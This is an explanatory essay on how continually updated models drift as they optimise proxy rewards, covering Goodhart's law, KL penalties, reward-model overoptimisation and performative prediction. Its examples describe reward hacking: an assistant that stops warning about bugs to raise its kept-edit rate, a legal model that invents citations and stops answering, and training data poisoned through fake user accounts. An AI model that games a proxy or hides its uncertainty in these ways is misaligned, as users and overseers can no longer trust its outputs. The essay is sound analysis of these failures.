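# Optimising a proxy metric while a model keeps being updated, and how this changes what its outputs mean

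## Proxies, continual adaptation and the meaning of an output

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Developers train AI models on proxies because the things they want from a model, such as correct or useful answers, are hard to check one by one. Many developers also practise continual adaptation, which means they keep training a model after its release, on new data or on feedback from its use. Each round of training changes the model in ways that raise the proxy, but the property it stands for can stay the same or get worse. The updates can also change what a reader may conclude from an output, even when its wording stays the same.

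The developers of a coding assistant want the edits it proposes to programmers' files to be correct and useful, which is the intended property. They cannot inspect every edit, so they use the proportion that users keep, the kept-edit rate, as a proxy. This is reasonable because users mostly keep good code and undo bad code, but they also keep bad code that they have not read closely and undo good code because they have changed their minds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) expresses such a relation as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. In this example, the bad edits that users keep and the good ones that they undo make up ξ.

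Concern about optimising proxies is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. That July, the British economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on only limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Later writers have sorted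 the failures this wording covers into four kinds.

### One update cycle

For the coding assistant, one round of continual adaptation goes like this:

1. A user asks for a change to a file, and the current checkpoint (the saved state of the model after its latest update) proposes an edit.
2. The developers' software records what the user does next: keeps the edit, undoes it, or writes back to complain.
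3. A scoring rule turns the record into a number, the reward. Here it might be 1 for an edit that is still in the file some time later and 0 for one that the user has removed. In other systems the number comes from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check of the final answer.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the very many numbers that fix how it responds, so that outputs with above-average reward become more probable and outputs with below-average reward less so.
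5. The developers run the new checkpoint on a set of test tasks. If it has not got noticeably worse, they release it, and the next round starts from its answers.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, can complete such a cycle on its Composer model about every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

Correctness matters in step 4 only insofar as it affects the reward. Only step 5 uses other measures, and its tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

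Some features that people describe as an assistant "learning" change only the model's input, not its weights. An assistant with a memory feature might save a note that a user prefers short function names, and the software then adds that note to the user's later requests. Deleting the note restores the old behaviour. Document retrieval similarly looks up relevant pages and gives them to the model along with the question. A weight update can alter the answers that every user gets, even on requests unlike anything in the feedback, and there is no note to read or delete. To reverse it reliably, the developers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

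### Policy, KL divergence and entropy

A policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. It is usually written π(y | x), the probability that the model produces output y given input x. Memory and retrieval change x, while an update changes π.

Suppose the assistant sometimes attaches a warning to an edit: "I have not checked this with empty files." Suppose also that warnings make users nervous, so that they undo an edit with a warning more often than they would undo the same edit without one. An assistant whose reward is the kept-edit rate will then come to warn less. Take one tricky request, on which its edit will contain a bug whether it warns or not. An early checkpoint warns 70% of the time on this request, and a later checkpoint 10%. (These figures, and all the others for the assistant, are invented.)

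KL divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum is over all possible outputs, and using natural logarithms gives the result in nats. If P is the later checkpoint and Q is the early one, the sum for the two outputs "warn" and "do not warn" is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3), or about 0.79 nats. Two identical policies would give 0. Swapping P and Q changes the result to about 1.03 nats.

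Developers use this quantity as a brake. In the standard method for training on human preferences, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, the policy has to maximise

expected reward − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. If the early checkpoint is the reference and β is 0.1, dropping most of the warnings on this request costs about 0.08 points of reward. The change pays if it raises the share of kept edits by more than 8 percentage points. The penalty depends on the size of the move and takes no account of whether the move is a good one.

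Entropy measures how spread out a single policy's choices are:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

On this request, the early checkpoint's 70% and 30% probabilities give an entropy of about 0.61 nats, and the later checkpoint's 10% and 90% give about 0.33. With two options, entropy ranges from 0, for a policy that never varies, to ln 2, or about 0.69. It doesn't depend on which option is more likely, so a checkpoint that warned 90% of the time would also have an entropy of about 0.33.

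A real output is a long string of tokens (words or pieces of words). There are too many possible strings to sum over, so engineers estimate both quantities from samples, often token by token.

### Two senses of meaning

Conventional meaning is what words refer to in ordinary language. At both checkpoints, the warning conventionally means that the assistant has not checked the edit with empty files. Evidential meaning is what a reader may infer about the world or the model from the fact that the output appeared. It is the change from P(state), the probability before the reader sees the output, to P(state | output). An update can change an output's evidential meaning without changing its conventional meaning.

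The distinction owes a good deal to *Meaning* (1957), in which the philosopher Paul Grice separated natural from non-natural meaning. "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning, and nobody can sensibly add that the patient does not have measles. "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" is an example of non-natural meaning, and one can add that the bus is not full because the conductor has made a mistake.

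The match with Grice's distinction is not exact. Natural meaning in his sense guarantees the fact, while evidential meaning only has to make it more or less likely. On his account, a speaker who means something non-naturally must intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. Whether a language model has such intentions is an open question, but the conventional meaning of its sentences doesn't depend on the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice wanted to explain the standing meaning of a sentence by what people had meant by it on particular occasions. For an English sentence, those people are its human speakers, and the sentence keeps the meaning they gave it when a model produces it.

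The bus bell has both sorts of meaning. Passengers who hear three rings can infer that the bus is probably full, provided that conductors ring three times only when it is. If the company started paying conductors for each ring, three rings would still be the code for a full bus, but passengers would learn less and less from hearing them.

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis gave a simple model of where such codes come from, and *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) builds on it. A state occurs at random. A sender sees the state and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get the same payoff if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start. Payoffs stay the same if both players swap the signals in the same way, so only the players' habits make a signal stand for a particular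 state. Lewis calls the result a signalling system when the act always fits the state.

Lewis showed that a signalling system can satisfy Grice's definition of non-natural meaning. But Franke points out in *Signal meaning* that this works only for players to whom one can sensibly ascribe practical reasoning, which excludes flowers and neurons. Skyrms avoids this restriction by measuring the information a signal carries by how far it moves the probabilities. The measure is again KL divergence, this time between a reader's probabilities after the signal and before it. It is convenient for language models because it requires no assumption about anybody's mind.

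The measure gives a slightly surprising result for the assistant. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 edits are faulty at both checkpoints. The early checkpoint warns on 140 of the faulty edits and 40 of the sound ones, and the later checkpoint warns on 20 faulty edits and 8 sound ones.

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, before looking for a warning | 20% | 20% |
| Faulty, given a warning | 78% (140 of 180) | 71% (20 of 28) |
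| Faulty, given no warning | 7% (60 of 820) | 19% (180 of 972) |

A warning is still good evidence of a fault, but the absence of one now carries almost no information, down from about 0.063 nats to 0.0007. A user who learned from the early checkpoint that 93 in 100 edits without a warning are sound will keep trusting such edits, and will see no reason on the screen to stop. Testing the edits themselves at step 5 would not reveal the change either, because the share of faulty ones is the same as before.

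The *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* on Peter Godfrey-Smith's website states that Skyrms's probabilities of the states given a signal depend on the sender's dispositions, meaning the rule the sender follows and any imperfections in carrying it out. Updating a model's weights changes its dispositions, so users of the later checkpoint are in effect dealing with a new sender that has the same name and vocabulary as the old one.

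Training can also build up a signal's meaning, as it does in Skyrms's models. In one of them, the sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball of a different colour for each signal, and draws a ball to decide what to send. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball to choose an act. After a success, each player adds another ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process provably converges to a signalling system with probability one. Step 4 of the update cycle is similar, but it reinforces an edit when the user keeps it, whether or not the edit is good, whereas Lewis's game reinforces choices when the act fits the state, which benefits both players. The proof applies to the game with a common payoff, which a proxy only approximates.

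Skyrms also disagrees with Grice in holding that all meaning is natural meaning, and that conventional meaning is the kind of natural meaning that evolution and learning create. If he is right, further learning can change conventional meaning, and a model trained long enough for reward could come to use a familiar word for something else.

The developers also rely on a signal, treating the kept-edit rate as evidence of the quality of the edits. In the example, the rate rises because the warnings are gone, even though the code has not improved. Goodhart's remark was about a similar signal, the money supply, which had been decent evidence about inflation until central banks began to base policy on it.

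The evidential meaning of an output can change even when training has not gone wrong. If the assistant became a better programmer, so that 5% of its edits were faulty instead of 20%, and it still warned on 70% of faulty edits and 5% of sound ones, the chance of a fault given a warning would drop from 78% to 42% because faults had become rarer. To tell whether a shift in P(state | output) reflects a problem with training, one has to know whether the states have become more or less common or the model has changed when it produces the output.

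The machine-learning literature has no agreed term for change in evidential meaning. Researchers study it piecemeal, under names such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), miscalibration (stated confidence that does not match accuracy), unfaithful reasoning and language drift. A related problem, behaviour that earns a high proxy score without delivering the intended property, has many names. Wang and colleagues call it "reward hacking" and list reward gaming, reward overoptimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives. These terms classify what a model does to get its score or pursue its goal, but do not describe what a reader can still conclude from its outputs.

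## How a proxy and its intended property separate, and what repeated updates add

Developers pick a proxy because it agrees with the intended property on the outputs they have seen. Training then changes the outputs, and the agreement may not carry over to the new ones. Reward models are especially prone to this. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a shortage of data, since people can rate only a tiny part of what a language model might write. The reward model has to generalise to the rest, and it gives some unfamiliar text the wrong score. Some of these scores are too high and some too low. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to get high scores from the reward model, so the policy moves towards the text that the reward model overrates.

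### One run against a fixed proxy

Finding where a proxy and its intended property separate requires measuring both throughout a training run, and human judgements are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold reward without using it in the optimisation.

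They optimised the proxy in two ways, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the kept answers follow a new distribution. Its KL divergence from the policy's original distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, as in step 4 of the update cycle.

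Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the starting policy's gold reward set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α governs the early gains, and β, which is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty, governs how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In both cases the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, and the part of the run after the peak is called overoptimisation.

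With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope of the second formula's curve is α − β − β ln d, or 0.6 − 0.4 ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = 1.5. The gold reward therefore peaks at about 1.8, when d is near 4.5 and the divergence from the starting policy is about 20 nats. It returns to zero when ln d = 2.5, where d is about 12.2 and the divergence is about 148 nats. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training. Developers with only the proxy score would see nothing unusual at either point.

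The best-of-n formula has passed one test of its predictions. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt may not follow them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes and had a positive gold reward again.

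A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy neither reduced over-optimisation nor made it much worse. Adding a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

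The rise and fall has since become the usual description of training against a reward model, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) still uses it. How deep the fall goes depends on how common very large overestimates are among the proxy's errors. The gold reward is also a model's score, so the experiment leaves out any further gap between people's ratings and what they really want.

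### A legal model that stopped answering

Some tasks have definite answers, so the intended property can be measured without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal-reasoning tests. They instructed the model to reason about the case, then finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

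The proxy was a weighted sum of three counts: citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3). Sahoo and Shenk measured each count in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at three above or below. The sum did not depend on the answer. They also logged a true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 where their software could find no answer, but they did not train on it. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question (here eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

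Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near 0, even though the model's behaviour changed a lot. On a separate set of 320 cases, the original model answered 90% of the questions, getting 50% of the total right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. The trained model answered 10.9%, getting 7.2% of the total right, for an average of about 0.035. Guessing and not answering earn nearly the same true reward, so a model can switch from one to the other with little change in the average.

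Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on 84 held-out cases at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476. Its accuracy fell from 0.500 (42 cases right) to 0.440 (37) and then 0.333 (28). When training ended, it gave a readable answer in only 5 of the 84 cases, and 1 of those was correct. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, but accuracy did not improve across these three checkpoints, probably because this proxy had nothing to do with correctness.

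The cause may simply be the limit on response length. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, but the proxy score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training. Since the answer had to come last, the limit often cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and they suggest retesting it with a higher limit. The model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered in the larger set, compared with 55.6% before training. This hints that training did not reduce its legal ability, but 35 answers are few, and the results on the smaller set suggest the opposite. The study used one model and one random seed, so the sizes of these effects could easily differ in another run.

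Sahoo and Shenk had also built a diagnostic for this kind of failure, the Confidence Theater Score, which rates how lawyerly a response looks from 0 to 1. They computed it from citations, jargon and length, the same features as the proxy, and in practice length dominated it. Before training, scores on the 84 cases ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards they bunched near 0.99, and almost all the responses were wrong. The score could show that responses had become longer and more lawyerly, but not which ones were good. They conclude that a monitor has to be structurally independent of the proxy.

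The meaning of a citation also changed. A citation in a legal argument normally suggests that the writer knows of a relevant case. The trained model produced about 0.61 citations per response, up from 0.06, because citations earned reward whether or not they were relevant or even real. On the 84 cases, Sahoo and Shenk's software extracted 12 case names, five of which were "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed an automatic plausibility check, which required only that each party's name have at least three characters. Some may be shortened names of real cases, so a reader would have to look each one up.

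### How small updates add up

Both experiments followed a single run from a fixed start. A continually adapted model has no natural end to its training, and developers may feel safe if they keep each update small. Suppose every update moves the policy 0.01 nats from the previous checkpoint, so d is 0.1 for each step.

If 100 updates of 0.01 nats each all push in the same direction, the distances add, so d reaches 10 and the KL divergence from the start is about 100 nats. If the updates push in random directions, they are mostly at right angles to one another, because a model with billions of weights has so many directions to move in. The squares of the distances then add, by Pythagoras's theorem, and the total is about 1 nat.

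This arithmetic is exact for a simple policy that outputs a number drawn from a bell curve of fixed width. The KL divergence is half the square of the shift in the curve's mean, measured in standard deviations. A step of 0.01 nats is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, and 100 such steps in one direction make a shift of 14, or 100 nats. For a language model the arithmetic is approximate, and it becomes less accurate the further the model moves. The coding assistant's choice between warning and not warning on one request can never move 100 nats, since dropping the warning altogether moves it only 1.2, and totals as large as 100 are possible only because real outputs are long strings.

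Updates push the model in the same direction when the proxy is wrong in the same way every time. Users who undo edits with warnings this week will probably do so next week, whereas random differences in who uses the assistant on a given day vary between rounds and largely cancel. Updates that really improve the code would also point in the same direction, so how far the model has moved doesn't by itself show whether the changes are good. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which is the pattern for steps that point in the same direction.

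Lowering the assistant's warning rate on the tricky request from 70% to 10% would take about ten updates of 0.01 nats each on that request, all in the same direction. The first would lower the rate to about 63%, a change that is easy to overlook.

On the worked curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4, aligned updates give the following:

| Aligned updates | d | KL divergence from the start (nats) | Gold reward |
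|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 122 | 12.2 | 149 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The gold reward peaks after about 45 updates. The 46th update is the same size as the ones that helped, and nothing marks it as the turning point. The table is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to single runs against one fixed proxy, and its coefficients could change when developers collect new data between updates. The table also doesn't cover the random case. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without improving either score.

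A KL penalty prevents this build-up only if its reference model stays fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that practical algorithms for repeated training can measure the penalty from the previous round's policy instead. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per nat, and 100 updates move a policy 100 nats from where it started. Measured from a fixed reference at the starting point, the penalty is 10 points. If the reference is reset to the latest checkpoint after every update, and each update moves the policy 0.01 nats from that checkpoint, the penalty is 0.001 points per update and 0.1 points in total.

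### A model that supplies its own training data

In repeated RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences, train the policy on it, and then have people compare new answers from the updated policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this cycle and names Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems built with it. Similarly, the coding assistant's users can react only to edits that the current checkpoint proposes.

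As a result, behaviour that training has made rare also becomes rare in the data. On 1,000 requests like the tricky one, the early checkpoint gives 700 warnings for users to react to, and the later checkpoint gives 100. A checkpoint that warned 1% of the time would give 10. If users then came to value warnings, the developers would have little evidence of it, and the policy would have few examples to learn from. According to *General Exploratory Bonus*, the standard method relies on the policy's remaining randomness for exploration.

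There is only weak evidence that a model trained on its own outputs exaggerates its habits with each round when nobody selects among those outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated training on synthetic documents rarely amplified a trait. In two examples, one of them misaligned behaviour, amplification appeared only at a sample size of 30, and larger samples left the trait unchanged or weakened it. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that generative models retrained on their own data stabilise if generated data make up a small enough share of the training data.

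Selection by users is more worrying. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* calls repeated training on fresh user preferences a plausible way to push a model further towards a trait. Users may consistently favour flattery, optimism or warmth, and their tastes may drift towards what the models already do. The paper adds that users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme, which would limit the process, though perhaps only after the trait had become stronger than is desirable.

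### Users who adapt to the model

Suppose users of the coding assistant keep every sound edit and undo the faulty ones they notice. If 200 of 1,000 edits are faulty and users notice 60% of those, they keep 880 edits. After some months of good experiences, they read less closely and notice only 30%. They now keep 940, so the kept-edit rate has risen from 88% to 94% although the quality of the code hasn't changed. The next update also starts from worse data, because 140 of the 200 faulty edits now receive full reward, up from 80.

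Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

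θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A performatively stable model can differ from a performatively optimal one. A model is stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model gives rise to.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, the stable model forecasts heads at 75% in one of two situations, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, which raises the true rate to only about 77%. It overstates the chance of heads but has a lower squared error, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. A developer who measured only the error would prefer a model that does well partly by changing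 the outcome it forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues give exact conditions under which retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model. They use three quantities: ε is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters, L bounds how fast the slope of the loss can change, and m is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Retraining converges if L is finite, m is positive and ε < m/L. The last condition means that people must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. If any one of the three fails, retraining may never settle.

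They give a simple case of this, which is easy to adapt to the assistant. In the adapted version, the assistant displays a number from 0 to 1 predicting whether a bug in an edit will survive into the finished program. If the number is 0.5 or above, users check the edit and remove the bug; otherwise nobody checks and the bug survives. If the model displayed 1, no bugs would survive, and retraining on those records would make it display 0. Users would then stop checking, bugs would survive, and the next retraining would return the number to 1. The number would alternate forever, because each version would correctly predict the data it was trained on but not the data collected while it was in use.

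People may also adapt to get a better result. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change features such as their number of open credit lines to look like safer borrowers, while their real chance of default stays the same. The size of each change is proportional to the feature's weight in the bank's model. All the simulated applicants shift a given feature by the same amount, so the bank can still use it to separate good risks from bad after retraining. If only some applicants knew how to do this, the feature would predict repayment less well, and retraining could not restore the lost information.

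### Refitting the reward model

With a fixed reward model, a policy has all the time it needs to find the errors. Refitting the reward model on the policy's latest answers should remove some of them before they do much harm. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. They assumed that refitting leaves α and β unchanged and that the distances covered in each round add up. If k rounds divide a total distance d equally between them, the gold reward becomes

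R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is higher by βd ln k than with a single reward model. In the worked example, 100 aligned updates against one reward model leave the gold reward at 0.79. If the developers refit the reward model every 25 updates, k is 4 and the gold reward comes to about 6.3. Each round covers a distance of only 2.5 and stops while the curve is still climbing. Gao and colleagues presented this as a calculation from simplifying assumptions and left the experiment to others.

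Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion stood in for human raters. In each round they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, labelled the pairs with the gold model, fitted a new proxy and trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and tested the results on 2,000 unseen instructions. They used eight random seeds for every arrangement except one, which had four.

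Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model had negative gold rewards. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model still had positive gold rewards at that distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods it levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every arrangement.

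How to handle old preference data was one of the two choices that mattered most. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, but it makes each refit take more compute than the last. Averaging or otherwise combining the reward models from different rounds did not work as well as pooling when the reward models were small, though with larger ones some combinations came close by the fourth round.

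The other choice was where to start the policy each round. Restarting from the original model was the most robust option. The refitted reward model retained information from earlier rounds, and the policy's drift did not accumulate. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the last policy, KL divergence built up across rounds and the policy's entropy fell. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but the results did not match those from restarting, and the worst runs did not recover.

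These results support Gao and colleagues' expectation that refitting helps, but not the assumption that every round helps equally. They are a less direct test of the case where training continues from the last policy, because Gao and colleagues assume that each round stops after a short distance, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps every round and had already overoptimised in the first. Shorter rounds might have worked better, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who does not restart. Whether shorter rounds would help is an important open question for continual adaptation, since developers who update a model every few hours would normally continue from its latest weights.

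They also connect their experiment to Perdomo and colleagues' theory. A reward model determines which policy training produces, and that policy determines the data for the next reward model. A performatively stable reward model would be one that stays the same when refitted on that data. The convergence proof does not cover this case, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

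The gold model in this experiment labelled every new comparison by the same standard that Wolf and colleagues used to judge success. Users are less reliable labellers. Refitting on the reactions of people who dislike warnings would make the reward model predict their dislike more accurately, without narrowing the gap between their reactions and the quality of the code. If developers use the kept-edit rate directly as the reward, there is no reward model to refit.

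Gauthier and colleagues argue that refitting the reward model can make matters worse. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's current outputs will change it. In their analysis, the policy moves to outputs that the reward model overrates, those outputs become the reward model's next training data, and the refit can reinforce the errors. They call this alignment collapse. In a small simulation with a known true reward, the policy at first approached the best output and then drifted away from it, even though the reward model kept receiving accurate labels. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one often repaired much of the damage.

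Their remedy adjusts the score of each output by an estimate of how far training the reward model on that output would change its score. An output that the reward model overrates therefore loses points. They tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, with a second model supplying the preferences, and then used a third model to compare answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the adjusted policy won 63% of comparisons against ordinary repeated RLHF. This version uses the source of preferences to select which answer to reinforce, so some of its advantage may come from better information. A version that estimates the adjustment from the two latest reward models won 55%, with 374 ties. These results show that the ordinary method left room for improvement, but not that it had made the model worse than it was at the start, so the evidence for collapse comes mainly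 from the mathematics and the small simulations.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a case in which refitting worked, but slowly. It studied a bias that RLHF amplifies because answers showing it tend to win comparisons. In each new round, the researchers took four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far, ranked them with GPT-4.1, added the rankings to the old data and trained again from the initial model. This is close to the setup that Wolf and colleagues found most robust. Even so, the bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Growth slowed in the fourth round and largely stopped in the fifth, by which time the data contained fewer pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased. Reducing the bias also lowered the quality of the responses somewhat.

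## The kinds of Goodhart failure

Refitting a reward model corrects only some of a proxy's errors, so the right remedy depends on why the proxy failed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant first proposed these in 2017.

### Regressional failure

If a measure M equals the goal value G plus an error ξ, outputs with a very high M usually have both a high G and a high ξ. Selecting for M therefore selects partly for error, and the goal value is lower than the measured value. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the simplest and most fundamental kind of Goodhart failure, and unavoidable with any inexact measure.

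If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected goal is a fixed fraction of the measure:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the goal and the error both have variance 1, an output with M = 4 has an expected goal of 2. If the error's variance is 4 instead, the expected goal is only 0.8. In both cases, the output with the highest M is still the best choice.

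Suppose the coding assistant's developers train 20 candidate checkpoints in each round and release the one with the highest kept-edit rate in a short trial. The candidates' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and chance differences between the users who try them add an error of the same size. On average, the winner's measured rate will be 2.6 points above the typical candidate's, but its true quality will be only 1.3 points higher. Over ten such rounds, the measured gains would add up to 26 points, while the true improvement would be 13.

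A second trial of the winner with new users corrects the estimate, because its errors are independent of those in the first trial. Larger trials also help, by shrinking ξ. Neither would help with users' dislike of warnings, because new users would share it.

### Extremal failure

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which developers saw it track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this goes wrong.

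In the first kind, called model insufficiency, the developers fitted a rule that is too simple. Suppose that x lines of explanatory comments add x − 0.05x² to the usefulness of an edit. The early checkpoint writes between 0 and 3 lines, and over that range a reward model that gives one point per line is roughly right, since three lines add 2.55. Adding one line per update makes edits more useful until they have 10 lines, which add 5. Twenty lines add nothing and 30 lines reduce usefulness by 15, but the reward model gives 30 lines a score of 30.

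In the second, a change in regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The limit on response length in Sahoo and Shenk's legal study was probably such a boundary.

The remedy is to keep the policy close to the outputs on which the proxy was fitted, through early stopping or a KL penalty with a fixed reference, or to collect new judgements on the outputs the policy now produces. Staying close does not help with regressional failure, because the proxy is just as noisy on the starting policy's outputs.

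### Causal failure

A proxy can be a good sign that the goal has been met without helping to achieve it. Suppose the early checkpoint works through a hard request in detail in half of its attempts. When it does, the edit is correct, and 80% of these edits include a test (a short program that checks the code). When it does not, the edit is wrong, and 10% of these edits include a test. Of 1,000 edits, 450 have tests, and 400 of those are correct.

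Showing users only the edits with tests would therefore raise the share of edits they see that are correct from 50% to 89%. If the developers instead reward the checkpoint for including tests, it may learn to attach one to every edit. The share would then stay at 50%, and a test would no longer be evidence of careful work.

Selecting on the proxy works here, but intervening on it fails. This distinguishes causal failure from the regressional and extremal kinds, which selection alone can cause. Reinforcement learning is somewhere between selection and intervention. It reinforces everything that led to an edit with a test, including the detailed working, but attaching a trivial test is presumably much easier to learn.

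Manheim and Garrabrant list three interventions that cause problems. A regulator, their word for whoever is optimising, may act on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, on a step between them, or directly on the metric. A teacher who coaches pupils in exam technique acts on a shared cause of their scores in two tests, which makes the scores less closely related. A teacher who changes the grades acts directly on the metric.

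An experiment can reveal the problem before training does. The developers could instruct the checkpoint to include a test on a random half of requests, then compare how many edits are correct in each half. If the halves are equally good, rewarding tests is pointless. Such an experiment shows only the effects of the amounts the developers try, so comparing no comments with three lines of comments would not have shown the effect of 30 lines.

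### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, someone else influences the proxy to serve their own goal. A company that sells a software library could open thousands of accounts with the coding assistant and keep only the edits that use its library. The kept-edit rate would then partly measure how often edits use the library, and the next update would make such edits more common for all users. The company would only need to guess that the developers train on kept edits.

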